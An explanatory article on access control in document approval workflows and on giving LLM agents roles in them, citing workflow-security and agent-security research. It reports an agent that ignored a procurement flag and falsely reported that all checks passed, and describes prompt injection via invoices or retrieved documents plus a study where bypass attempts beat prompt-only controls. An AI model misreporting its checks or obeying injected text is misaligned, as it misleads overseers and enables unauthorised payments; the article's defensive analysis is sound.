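# Access control in document routing workflows that involve LLM agents

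## What does access control do in a document workflow?

Access control determines which people and programs may do what to which resources in a computer system. A document routing workflow passes a document through defined steps until someone releases, pays, files or refuses it. Access control in such a workflow determines who may read the document, who may change it, and who must approve it before it has any effect outside the workflow. Organisations route invoices, purchase orders, contracts and controlled records this way, and software has run many of these workflows since the 1990s. *Terminology & Glossary* (1999), published by an industry body called the Workflow Management Coalition, defines a workflow as the automation of a business process in which documents, information or tasks pass from one participant to another under procedural rules. Software makers now also use large language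 models in some of the steps, and a model that reads an invoice or approves an order needs permissions too.

Document workflows control access mainly through permissions, approvals and an audit trail. A permission is a rule that lets a principal (a person, service account or agent) perform a given operation on a given resource. An approval is an authorised reviewer's recorded decision to allow one specified action on one specified document. The audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of who did what to which document, when and under what authority.

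### One purchase order, six steps

A purchase order workflow uses all three controls. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (Karapetyan and Gutin, 2021) describes a six-step version used in several access control papers. Suppose an employee wants to buy $18,000 worth of laptops. Eight users at the company take part in purchasing, and each step has its own list of who may do it.

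| Step | What the person does | Who may do it | Who does it in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the order | Enters the supplier, the goods and the price | Users 1, 2 | User 1 |
| 2. Approve the order | Accepts or refuses it; an accepted order goes to the supplier | Users 2, 3 | User 2 |
| 3. Sign for the goods | Confirms the delivery on a goods received note | Users 1, 3 | User 1 |
| 4. Create the payment | Turns the supplier's invoice into a payment to be approved | Users 3, 4 | User 4 |
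| 5. Countersign for the goods | Confirms the delivery a second time | Users 3, 4, 5, 8 | User 3 |
| 6. Approve the payment | Accepts or refuses it; an accepted payment goes to the supplier | Users 5, 6, 7 | User 5 |

The numbering only roughly follows the order in time. *Automated Validation of Security-sensitive Web Services specified in BPEL and RBAC* (Calvi, Ranise and Viganò, 2010) specifies the dependencies between the steps. Someone must create and then approve the order before any other step. The payment can be prepared while the two signatures on the delivery come in, and the approval of the payment comes last.

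The lists of users are permissions. Steps 2 and 6 are approvals, each of which allows a single action, either sending this order or making this payment. The two signatures on the goods received note instead confirm that the laptops arrived, which the payment approval relies on. Every step leaves an entry in the audit trail. The Workflow Management Coalition gives the date, the time and the type of work as examples of what a system may record at each change of state. An investigator would also want at least the name of the person and the version of the order that the person approved.

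An employee who could do all six steps alone could order from a company he owned, sign for laptops that never came and pay himself. The lists make this harder, but the same person can still be on several of them (user 3 is on four). Karapetyan and Gutin therefore add rules that span steps, mainly separation of duty, which bars one person from doing both of two given steps.

### Who someone is, and what they may do

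When user 2 logs in with a password and a code from a phone, authentication establishes that the person at the keyboard has the right to use the name "user 2". Authorisation determines whether user 2 may approve this order. NIST (2013), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two in its draft guide to attribute-based access control, which defines authorisation as the decision to permit or deny a principal access to a specific object. A thief with user 2's password and phone can get past authentication and gain all of user 2's permissions. Even with a secure login, an honest employee may hold permissions that she should never have had.

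Authorisation also depends on the operation. NIST lists discovering, reading, creating, editing, deleting and executing as operations that a system may need to control separately, and a document workflow adds approving, forwarding and releasing. The person who signs for the laptops has to read the order to compare it with the delivery, but does not need to change the quantity. User 5 may approve the payment without being able to edit the bank details on it. Approval and release can also be assigned to different accounts, so that user 5 records a decision and a service account connected to the bank moves the money.

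Forwarding is the operation people most easily overlook, because anyone who can read a document seems able to pass it on. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat reading and forwarding as separate decisions, so access to a document need not include permission to forward it. For example, an employee may be allowed to see one supplier's discounted prices but not to send them to a competing supplier.

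Current products make some of these distinctions in detail. Camunda's *User task authorization*, part of the documentation for a commercial workflow engine, describes separate permissions to read, claim, update and complete a task. In the purchase-order workflow, completing the task would record an approval. A default role lets ordinary workers read, claim and complete only the tasks that name them, or a group they belong to, as assignee or candidate. But an administrator can also grant permissions over a whole process, and these take precedence. Someone with process-wide permission to update tasks can also complete them, and the software skips the check on the individual task. An administrator who grants this permission so that a colleague can edit task details may not notice that it also lets the colleague approve purchase orders.

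### Four ways to write a permission

The rule for step 2 determines who may approve the laptop order. Its simplest form is an access list, such as "Users 2 and 3 may approve purchase orders." Anyone can check such a list quickly, but someone has to edit it whenever an approver joins, leaves or changes jobs. In a company with thousands of staff and many kinds of document, out-of-date entries pile up.

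Roles attach permissions to job titles, as in the rule "Anyone who holds the purchasing administrator role may approve purchase orders." Calvi and colleagues write the example this way, with clerks and administrators in purchasing and in finance and a manager above them. The finance clerk may create the payment and the finance administrator may approve it. Roles can inherit permissions from one another, so the manager can approve orders and payments without any entry that grants this directly. Inheritance is convenient, but it can also give senior people more permissions than anyone intended.

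Roles are too coarse if the right approver depends on the order itself. Attribute-based rules, as defined in the final version of the NIST guide (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), compare properties of the principal, the document, the operation and sometimes the circumstances. For example, a rule might allow a principal to approve an order if both belong to the same department, the principal's spending limit is at least the order's value, and the financial year is still open. NIST lists as a main benefit that new staff need only the right attributes, not new rules. However, the decisions are only as good as the data, so anyone who can alter an order's recorded value can alter who may approve it.

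The remaining form uses relationships, as in "The line manager of the person who created the order may approve it." The approver depends on who created the order, and the system finds the approver by following a link in the company's records. The Workflow Management Coalition's model of an organisation already contains such links, including who reports to whom and who may stand in for whom.

In practice, systems mix these forms of access control. In Camunda, what a user with the default role may do also depends on a property of each task and on the user's membership of a group.

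### What the engine checks before a step starts

The workflow engine is the software that interprets the process definition (the stored description of the steps and the rules between them), starts a separate run for each document and moves that run forward. For step 6 of the laptop order, it works roughly as follows.

1. It checks the state of the run. Someone must have created the payment, and both signatures on the goods received note must be there.
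2. It evaluates any pre-condition, which the Workflow Management Coalition defines as a logical expression that decides whether a step may start. The expression can test data about the order, the date or time, or an outside event.
3. It works out who may do the step, for instance by looking up everyone with the finance administrator role, and puts the task on their lists.
4. When one of them opens the task and tries to complete it, the engine or an authorisation service beside it checks that this person has the permission.

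The first two checks concern the sequence of work, and the last two concern people. Calvi and colleagues model them as separate workflow and policy layers, and a correct process needs both. A policy that is too loose allows the wrong person to act, while one that is too tight leaves the order in a queue because nobody has permission to process it.

The engine also uses routing conditions to pick the route. In a variant of the purchase order from *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (2019), the delivery needs a countersignature only if the order exceeds a certain value, and cheaper orders take a branch with a single signature. With a threshold of $10,000, the laptop order would need both signatures.

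The engine needs only one number from the order to apply that condition, and it usually has no access to the rest. The Workflow Management Coalition separates the data that the engine uses for routing from "application data", the contents that the engine generally never handles. A conventional engine can therefore compare 18,000 with 10,000, but it cannot check whether the attached quotation is for laptops or whether the written justification makes sense. A person has to read those and type the number into the right field.

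### What an LLM agent can do in the process

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a document on, and carries them out through software tools. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the tool "assign reviewer" with the order's number and "user 3". The software that runs the agent finds the tool call, runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats this until the task ends. Microsoft calls this software the orchestrator. Microsoft's *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* describes tools as connectors that the orchestrator can invoke in response to a user's query or a business event.

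A tool call is only a request, so other software can refuse it before the action happens. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the availability of a tool, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to do. Having a payment tool does not give an agent authority to pay. Whether a program can hold authority at all is an older dispute. NIST recorded both positions in 2013. One is that an autonomous service can be a principal like any other, and the other is that every operation by a computer must be on behalf of some person or organisation.

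In the purchase-order workflow an agent might do any of these jobs:

- extract fields, such as the supplier, the amount and the order number on an invoice;
- classify the document, for instance by type, cost account or confidentiality;
- choose the next reviewer;
- recommend approval or refusal, with reasons, to a person who decides;
- decide, so that its own output counts as the approval or refusal;
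- execute the result, by sending the order, posting the invoice or releasing the payment.

The jobs near the end of the list need stronger permissions, but the list does not rank jobs by risk. An agent that only extracts fields may need permission only to read the invoice and fill in a form. But if it reads $18,000 as $1,800, the routing condition sends the order down the branch that requires one signature, and every later check works as designed but uses the wrong amount.

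*Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes a feature of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, that lets a designer build an approval process from human stages, AI stages and conditions. An AI stage receives written instructions and documents and returns "approve" or "reject" with a rationale. In the worked example, an expense claim goes first to an AI stage, where a rejection ends the process. If the model approves a claim of $5,000 or less, the claim is approved without human review. If it approves a larger claim, the claim goes to a manager, then to a second AI stage that checks the budget, and then to finance staff, whose approval starts the payment.

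Sometimes the model reaches no decision, for example because its instructions conflict, and the request then moves to the next stage by default. If the next stage is the $5,000 condition, that default, taken literally, would let a small claim through with no decision from anyone, so a designer would want to put a human stage right after the model.

Microsoft gives conflicting advice on where to use the feature. Its *FAQ for AI Approvals* lists purchase orders and invoices among the typical uses, including automatic approval of standard orders that fit the budget and vendor list. But the FAQ also states that the system was not designed for decisions that affect finances, and the feature's main page recommends that financial transactions go to a human stage. The FAQ also warns of prompt injection, in which a document may contain hidden instructions that override the designer's.

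By the definition above, an AI stage is a borderline agent, because the model picks one of two answers and a flow designed by a person carries out the remaining steps. The Payables Agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting product, fits the definition better but has less control over the outcome. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the fields, matches the vendor, suggests accounts and writes a draft invoice. A person must approve any new vendor and the step from draft to invoice. The agent has its own user account, so the records attribute its actions to it rather than to an employee. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* adds that the account starts with a permission set that covers only the data, pages and actions needed to process vendor invoices. Administrators can attach further permission sets, so this narrow scope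 is a default that each company has to maintain.

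## How do fixed approval systems decide who may do each step?

Much of the thinking behind approval software goes back to *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, a 1987 paper by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military systems at the time focused on who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraudulent or mistaken changes to their records, and that accountants had ways to limit these long before computers.

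In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only through procedures that someone has certified to leave the records in a valid state. In the laptop order, user 4 cannot type a row into the payments file herself. She runs "create payment", which looks for an approved order, writes the payment and adds an entry to an append-only log. The system stores each permission as a triple of a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may change for that user, so permission to run "create payment" on the purchase ledger does not let user 4 run it on the payroll. Data from outside, such as a supplier's invoice, might contain anything, so a procedure that takes it as input must either turn it into a valid record or reject it.

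Clark and Wilson also divide the work among several people, so that a fraud needs accomplices. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, because a programmer could otherwise leave a hole in the payment procedure and then exploit it.

A computer can enforce the triples, but people have to decide whether each procedure is correct and whether the table of triples separates duties. The table also stays the same until someone edits it, so user 4 has permission to create payments all day, whether or not an invoice is waiting for her.

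### Permissions that end with the task

In *An Authorization Model for Workflows* (1996), Vijayalakshmi Atluri and Wei-Kuang Huang addressed the problem of permanent permissions. In their model, each task has a time window and a template that names a role, a type of document and a privilege. When the task starts on a particular document, the system fills in the template and grants the privilege to one user for that document. The privilege ends when the task ends or the window closes, whichever comes first.

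Suppose the window for creating payments runs from 9:00 to 17:00 and the laptop invoice reaches user 4 at 10:00. Her privilege on that invoice begins then and ends when she finishes, say at 10:20. A thief who steals her password at 11:00 cannot use it to change the payment.

Kandala and Sandhu, in *Secure Role-Based Workflow Models*, get a similar result by tracking the state of each task instance. In their simplest model, a role's permission to execute a task covers every instance of that task. The model doesn't record when an instance is finished, so a user could execute it repeatedly and, for example, make the same payment twice. Their next model gives each instance a state. A new instance can only be executed. A running one can only be committed, which completes it, or aborted, which returns it to the start for another attempt, and only the user who executed it may do either. Once an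 instance is committed, the role's permissions no longer apply to it.

To enforce that last rule, or any other rule that refers to an earlier step, the system has to record who executed each step. The workflow's history is therefore an input to the next authorisation decision as well as evidence for auditors, and an error in it can let the wrong person perform a step.

### Rules that span several steps

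A workflow also needs rules about who may do each task, because a privilege that expires on time can still go to the wrong person. *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, 1999) illustrates such rules with a tax refund that requires two clerks and three managers. One clerk prepares a cheque, and two managers each approve or disapprove it. A third manager collects their decisions. The second clerk then issues the cheque if both managers approved it, or voids it if they did not.

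A clerk who prepares one cheque may issue another, but may not do both for the same cheque. Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, calls this historical separation of duty, while Bertino and colleagues call it dynamic. Static separation is stricter and bars anyone from holding both jobs. It is easy to check from the list of roles, but Crampton considers it unrealistic because it fails to capture most of the rules that organisations have. It also needs more staff. In an office with three clerks, static separation leaves at least one of the two jobs to a single person, whose absence stops every refund. Under the per-cheque rule, any two of the three can do the work.

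Bertino and colleagues also classify rules by when software can check them:

- A static constraint needs no run at all. An example is "At least three roles must take part", which the system can check against the workflow's definition.
- A dynamic constraint depends entirely on what happens during a run. For example, a clerk whose attempts to prepare the cheque have failed more than four times may not try again.
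- A hybrid constraint allows a partial check in advance. If only one person is authorised to approve cheques, the rule that two different managers approve can never hold, and the system can report this immediately. If several people are authorised, it still has to watch each run.

Five of Bertino and colleagues' seven example rules are hybrid, including all the separation rules. Developers previously had to write such rules into the code of individual tasks, which made the rules hard to manage across a large workflow. Bertino and colleagues translate them into a logic program instead. A planner works out the possible assignments of roles and users before a run starts, and plans again if, for example, a task aborts.

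Crampton doubted that computing every valid path would scale to large organisations. He instead described each rule as a set of events that must never all happen, such as user 1 raising a cheque and user 1 issuing it. A monitor refuses any request that would complete the set. This is simpler, but because the monitor checks each request only against past events, it can prevent every violation and still let a run reach a step that nobody may do.

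### Can the run finish?

The workflow satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of people lets a run finish without breaking any rule. Karapetyan and Gutin define an instance of it by four things:

- S, the set of steps;
- U, the set of users;
- A, which gives each step s a list A(s) of the users who may do it;
- C, the set of constraints, each of which covers at least two steps.

A plan π assigns each step s in S to a user π(s) in U. The plan is valid if π(s) is on the list A(s) for every step s and π satisfies every constraint in C. An instance is satisfiable if it has at least one valid plan.

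The purchase order has six steps, eight users and five constraints. Four of the constraints are separation rules. The fifth is a binding of duty, which requires the same person to do two steps. In this case, whoever creates the order must also sign for the goods, presumably because they know what they ordered.

| Constraint | Steps | Who may do them | Effect with these lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | Create the order; approve the order | Users 1, 2; users 2, 3 | User 2 cannot do both |
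| Different people | Create the order; create the payment | Users 1, 2; users 3, 4 | None, since nobody is on both lists |
| Different people | Sign for the goods; countersign | Users 1, 3; users 3, 4, 5, 8 | User 3 cannot do both |
| Different people | Create the payment; approve the payment | Users 3, 4; users 5, 6, 7 | None, since nobody is on both lists |
| Same person | Create the order; sign for the goods | Users 1, 2; users 1, 3 | User 1 must do both |

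The run described earlier, from user 1's order to user 5's approval of the payment, is Karapetyan and Gutin's example of a valid plan. Each user is on the list for every step they do. In table order, the pairs of steps that need different users have users 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 1 and 3, and 4 and 5. User 1 does both of the steps that must be done by the same user.

Two of the separation rules currently exclude nobody, but they could if the lists change. For example, if an administrator added user 5 to the list for creating payments, the rule that different people create and approve the payment would start to exclude some assignments. The binding rule has the largest effect, because only user 1 is on both of its lists. With user 1 fixed for those two steps, there are two choices for approving the order, two for creating the payment, four for countersigning and three for approving the payment. That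 gives 48 valid plans, out of 8⁶ = 262,144 ways to assign eight users to six steps.

Suppose user 2 creates the order. User 2 is on the list for that step, so a check of that step alone finds nothing wrong. User 3 approves the order, and the supplier ships $18,000 worth of laptops. Somebody then has to sign for them. The binding rule requires the user who created the order to sign, but the list for signing includes users 1 and 3, not user 2. No valid plan begins with user 2, but the problem only appears after the laptops have arrived and the supplier is waiting to be paid.

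A system could avoid this by checking, at every request, whether the rest of the run would still have a valid plan. It would then refuse user 2 at the first step, even though the list allows that user to do it. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes this as the run-time version of the problem. Without the check, an administrator has to deal with the stuck run. She can grant an extra permission, which departs from the company's policy, or cancel the run, which interrupts the company's business and in this case leaves a supplier unpaid.

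Changing the lists beforehand works better. The obvious change is to stop user 2 from creating orders. No run will then get stuck in this way, but purchasing still halts whenever user 1 is ill. Dos Santos and Ranise use the term "resiliency" for a workflow's ability to finish with some users missing, and this workflow cannot finish without user 1. Adding user 2 to the list for signing would fix both problems without breaking any of the five rules.

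A workflow that can be completed may still be easy to defraud, because the solver checks only the written rules. None of the five rules stops user 3 from approving the order, creating the payment and countersigning for the goods. If user 1 does the other two early steps and user 5 approves the payment, three people can complete the workflow. If users 1 and 3 collude, user 5 sees an approved order and two signatures from different people, and has little reason to refuse the payment.

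### How hard is it to find a valid plan?

With six steps, a person can find a plan on paper, but the general problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, and nobody knows one. Separation rules alone make the problem this hard. Suppose each step is a point, each user is a colour, and a line joins any two points whose steps need different people. A valid plan gives every point a colour from its own list of allowed colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is graph list colouring, which is NP-hard.

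Trying every plan soon becomes impractical, because n users and k steps give nᵏ plans. But real workflows usually have few steps, and many rules, including separation and binding rules, depend only on which steps share a person, not on who that person is. For such rules, an algorithm only needs to consider the ways to group steps by person. In the plan above, the same person creates the order and signs for the goods, and each remaining step has its own person. There are only 203 ways to group six steps. For each grouping that satisfies the rules, the algorithm looks for a different authorised user for each group, which is an easy matching problem. The running time grows steeply with the number of steps but only modestly with the number of users.

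Karapetyan and Gutin tested standard solving software on random cases of this problem, with ten times as many users as steps. They tuned the cases so that roughly half had no valid plan, because that mix is the hardest to solve. When they encoded the problem in terms of which steps share a person, the best solver handled 50 steps and 500 users in a median time of under a minute. With a plain encoding, the same solver handled only 19 steps. The cases are artificial, but 50 steps is long for an approval process.

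Some rules depend on who the users are. In one variant of the purchase order, user 7 may approve the payment if user 3 approved the order, but not if user 2 did. Karapetyan and Gutin handle these rules by trying alternative sets of authorisation lists. This adds little computation when there are few such rules and each needs few alternatives.

Theorists had also argued that the known algorithms for name-independent rules were close to the best possible. Their proofs assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards, so those proofs no longer support the claim. The claim may still be true, since the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in the blog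 post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Workflow satisfiability remains NP-hard, and the refutation gives companies no faster solver for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Thresholds, substitutes and deadlines

In commercial software, many of these rules are settings that administrators control. Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business management software, by default lets people approve documents they submitted if the approval step is assigned to them or to a group that includes them. An administrator has to turn on a setting called "Disallow approval by submitter" to prevent this. With the setting on, a final approver can't complete the approval of documents they submitted, so Microsoft advises against choosing a final approver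 who often submits documents.

When a value threshold removes a step from smaller orders, any rule that depends on that step stops applying to them. In dos Santos and Ranise's example, a bank checks an applicant's external credit rating only for loans above €10,000, so the rule that different people do the external and internal checks doesn't apply to smaller loans. The effect on the purchase order would be worse, because if only orders above $10,000 need a countersignature, the binding rule makes the person who created a $9,000 order the only person who confirms that the goods arrived. An employee could avoid the second signature by splitting the laptop order into two orders of $9,000. To catch this, the system would have to add up recent orders from the same employee or to the same supplier.

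Substitutes keep work moving when someone is away, but they can make other rules harder to satisfy. Bertino and colleagues rank roles, so if no refund clerk is available, a refund manager or a general manager may prepare the cheque. Another rule requires approvals to come from a higher role than the preparer's, unless general managers do all the work. Two different people must approve the cheque, so if a refund manager prepares it, the company needs two general managers to approve it.

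If user 2 goes on holiday and names user 1 as her substitute, user 1 could approve her own order in user 2's name unless the software applies the separation rule to the person actually acting. Comparing account names is also a weak test if one person controls both accounts, or if both belong to copies of the same agent.

Deadlines deal with approvers who are present but slow. In Dynamics 365, a designer can set a time limit for each approval step and an escalation path that passes an overdue task from one named person to the next. The path ends in a final action, such as rejecting or approving the document. A practitioner's guide from Blind Squirrel Publishing shows how to set up a path that names nobody else and simply approves the document when time runs out. The guide presents this as a way to do spot reviews, in which a manager looks at some documents and lets the rest through. That may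 be reasonable for low-value paperwork, but if the approver of an $18,000 payment missed the deadline, the record would show an approval even though no reviewer had made a decision.

Escalation also depends on people being notified. SAP, another maker of business software, can escalate a task that has not moved for a set number of days. According to its support article, administrators must open and save each new email template once, or SAP will not send the notifications. If an administrator misses this instruction, tasks could move to new approvers who receive no email about them.

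When a company cannot wait for the right person, an emergency override, often called "break glass" access, lets someone use a permission she does not normally hold. She usually has to give a reason, and the system marks the event for later review. This is in effect a planned version of the extra permission an administrator grants to rescue a stuck run. An override does limited harm if it covers one order and then expires, but if it leaves an administrator's account on the payment approval list for good, it weakens access control in every later run. Some regulations also require the software to enforce the order of steps, which leaves less room for overrides.

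### Flows that run under their owner's account

Companies also automate individual steps with tools such as Microsoft's Power Automate, which links programs together. An automated process in Power Automate, called a flow, reaches other services through connections, which hold somebody's login. A flow that several people can start may use the connection its designer configured or require each person to supply their own. Microsoft says that in the second case the flow runs in the context of the person who started it.

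The choice of whose connection a flow uses can defeat a separation rule. Suppose user 4 builds a flow that creates payments through her own connection and lets user 5 run it. User 5 is not on the list for creating payments, but the payment system accepts the request because it carries user 4's login. User 5 then approves the payment. This passes the separation check because the system recorded user 4 as the creator. If the flow had required user 5's own connection, the payment system would have refused to create the payment.

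According to Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*, a flow without a valid owner can fail if it uses connections tied to the former owner's account. Microsoft also tells administrators to update the credentials when a flow is only handed to a new owner, so that it keeps working. A company that promptly disables a former employee's account may therefore break its payment process. If it keeps the account open to avoid this, no current employee is responsible for a login that still works.

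Microsoft's *Support for service principal owned flows* describes an alternative in which an application's non-human identity, called a service principal, owns and runs the flow. The flow then doesn't depend on one person's employment. But co-owners can add and change the flow's actions, so a co-owner may be able to make it do things that her own account can't. The company therefore has to control who can edit the flow as carefully as it controls who can approve a payment.

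### Where fixed systems fail

Permissions tend to accumulate. An administrator facing a stuck order and an angry supplier has a strong reason to add somebody to a list, but nobody has an equally urgent reason to remove that person later. People also keep old roles when they change jobs, because removing a role might stop a run, while leaving it in place causes no visible trouble. Privileges that expire with each task only partly reduce the damage, because a person who still holds the old role remains eligible for the next task.

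Separation rules can catch some of these mistakes. If user 5 moves from approving payments to creating them and keeps both permissions, the rule that seemed redundant in the purchase order stops her from doing both steps for the same payment. The rule does not stop her from creating one payment and approving another, so two employees in her position could approve each other's payments.

The software has the least control over exceptions that people handle outside it. When user 2 cannot sign for the laptops, someone in finance might pay the supplier through the bank's website, and the workflow would still show the order as unpaid. Or user 1 might create the order again under her own name, with a false date, and sign for laptops that she never saw. The second run would satisfy all five constraints. Stricter rules can make such workarounds more common, because each new rule can block more legitimate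 orders.

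## What changes when a language model chooses the route?

A routing rule sends documents with the same field values down the same branch every time. If orders above $10,000 need a countersignature, the $18,000 laptop order takes the longer branch on every run. Before the workflow goes live, an administrator can check the rule with test orders of $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001. A workflow with five such conditions has at most 32 combinations of outcomes, so the administrator can test them all.

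A language model can instead build the sequence of steps during the run. Suppose the company gives an agent the laptop request, the supplier's quotation and the purchasing handbook, and tools for looking up records, assigning reviewers and sending orders. The agent might find that the supplier's contract expires next week and add a legal review that isn't in the process definition. A conventional engine could not do this, because it never reads the contract. But the route now depends on all the text the model reads, so nobody can test every case, and the same text can produce different routes on different runs.

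Adding a step also invalidates the earlier check that the run can finish. If the agent adds a legal review, and perhaps a rule about who may do it, the system has to look for a valid plan again. The agent therefore has to declare the new step early enough for the system to repeat that search.

Designers can reduce the uncertainty by making the agent plan first. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this plan-then-execute design with the common step-by-step design, in which the model reads the result of each tool call before it chooses the next. In plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole plan before it reads any outside data, and another component carries it out. A person can inspect the plan before it runs. Text in a supplier's invoice can't add a step to the plan, although it can still corrupt an amount or an account number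 that one step passes to the next. However, the plan can't adjust to what the agent finds. If it assumes a small order and the quotation comes to $18,000, the agent has to continue with a bad plan or make a new one after reading the outside data, which could then influence the new plan.

### Why permissions granted at the start are not enough

Zhou and Zhang identify three difficulties that follow from letting an agent choose its own path. One is that the plan is often incomplete when somebody grants the agent authority. At the start of the laptop order, nobody knows whether the agent will need the legal department's files. If the company grants access to everything that might be useful, the agent has far more permission than most orders require, but if it grants very little, the agent gets stuck. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages. The agent first gets limited permission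 to explore, looks for a plan within the permissions it has, and makes a separate request if it needs more.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on the plan it chooses. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions the agent currently has. The agent should look for a plan π in Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G. For example, it could compare laptop quotations on the company's own computers or upload them to an outside analysis service. Either plan might use only the permissions it needs, but the upload discloses suppliers' prices to another company. Least privilege, the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its present task needs, therefore has to apply to the choice of plan as well as to the permissions granted for it.

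Information can legitimately influence a decision without giving anyone authority to make it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The agent can use the directory to identify the recipient because the user has already authorised sending the report to the contact, but copying in Bob would be a new disclosure. Similarly, the agent can learn from a staff directory that user 2 approves purchase orders, but a note in the quotation that "no approval is needed" cannot remove user 2's step. The model receives both as text, so the surrounding software has to track where each piece came from and which decisions its source may determine.

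Restricting the format of an answer is not enough to protect confidential files. Suppose a source may reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. A "yes" could still release a confidential file, so the system has to check that the source has the authority to approve releases.

Delayed and simultaneous actions remain difficult to control. Suppose an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company gets two items. A retry after a timeout can also buy a second item if the original order went through. The usual remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it. The agent must check the limit and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Databases have long supported this, and services can recognise a retry by its identifier.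 But after a timeout, an agent may change the order or split it in two, and a new request then lacks the identifier that would mark it as a duplicate.

### An invoice that skipped procurement review

In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) work through a case in which an agent picks the wrong route although every tool works. The three Amazon researchers constructed the case to demonstrate a system that traces agents' mistakes to the documents and prompts behind them. They developed the system on real company data that they could not publish, so their evaluation uses synthetic records.

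In the example, a clerk asks an agent to validate a $45,000 consulting invoice before she submits it for payment. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It reads the payment procedure, last updated in January 2024, which sends professional-services invoices under $50,000 down the standard route to the accounts payable manager. In October 2024 the company lowered the threshold for procurement review to $25,000, but nobody updated the procedure.
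2. It looks up the vendor, which is approved and low-risk. The vendor's record also has a "requires procurement review" flag set to TRUE. The standard route doesn't mention the flag, and the agent ignores it.
3. It finds a purchase order for the same amount. The order's procurement approval is PENDING and it has no reference to a competitive bid. The agent ignores both.
4. It searches the knowledge base for the vendor's contract and finds a valid one. A search for procurement requirements would have turned up the new policy.
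5. It confirms that the budget has $127,500 left.

The agent then reports that all checks passed. The payment goes through, and an internal audit later flags it. Ordinary error monitoring would have missed this because no tool call failed.

A fixed rule with the old $50,000 threshold would have sent the invoice down the same route, so the outdated procedure is not a problem specific to language models. The ignored flag is more troubling, because a model's main advantage over a routing rule is that it can read the whole record and notice what the rule's author left out. Here the agent has two clear signs that procurement should be involved and follows the procedure anyway. A simple check that blocked payment while procurement approval was pending would have stopped the invoice, even with the wrong threshold in the procedure.

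Zhao and colleagues mostly blame the procedure, with an attribution score of 0.85, and treat the ignored fields as consequences of it. That makes sense for finding the document that needs correcting, but it is less satisfactory for access control, because at any given time some procedure will be out of date. The case is also invented, so we can't tell from it how often real agents overlook such flags.

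### Can a prompt serve as access control?

A developer could address this by adding a sentence to the agent's prompt, such as "Never pass an invoice while procurement approval is pending." Many developers already write their security rules this way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. The agent can also lose such rules during a long task, because the software shortens the agent's working text when it fills up. In another test cited in the paper, the shortened text kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints and storing them separately preserved most of them.

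A model may not follow an instruction even when it remains in the model's context. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases, five times each. Most cases were commands to run on a Windows computer. The cases included ordinary work, openly dangerous actions, and attempts to get a dangerous action past the control.

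Jing compared this with a design that puts the control outside the model. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has passed, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot change the gate, its rules or the log, and each approval works only once. The final version adds an operating-system sandbox, which limits which files a program can change, regardless of the gate's decision.

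| Control | Bypass attempts that succeeded | Legitimate tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% (53 of 59) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |
| Prompt only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% (56 of 59) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| Prompt only, GPT-6 Astra | 100% (59 of 59) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| No control at all | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% (0 of 54) |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0% (0 of 54) |
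| Full set of external checks | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% (0 of 54) |
| Full set of external checks plus sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The prompt-only figures would look better if an attentive person reviewed the agent's requests for approval. Jing counts each request as a success for the attacker, assuming that an agent working alone could grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, and a person could have denied those requests. Jing applies the same assumption to the external gate, so it does not explain the gap between the two approaches. The comparison is only approximate because the samples differ.

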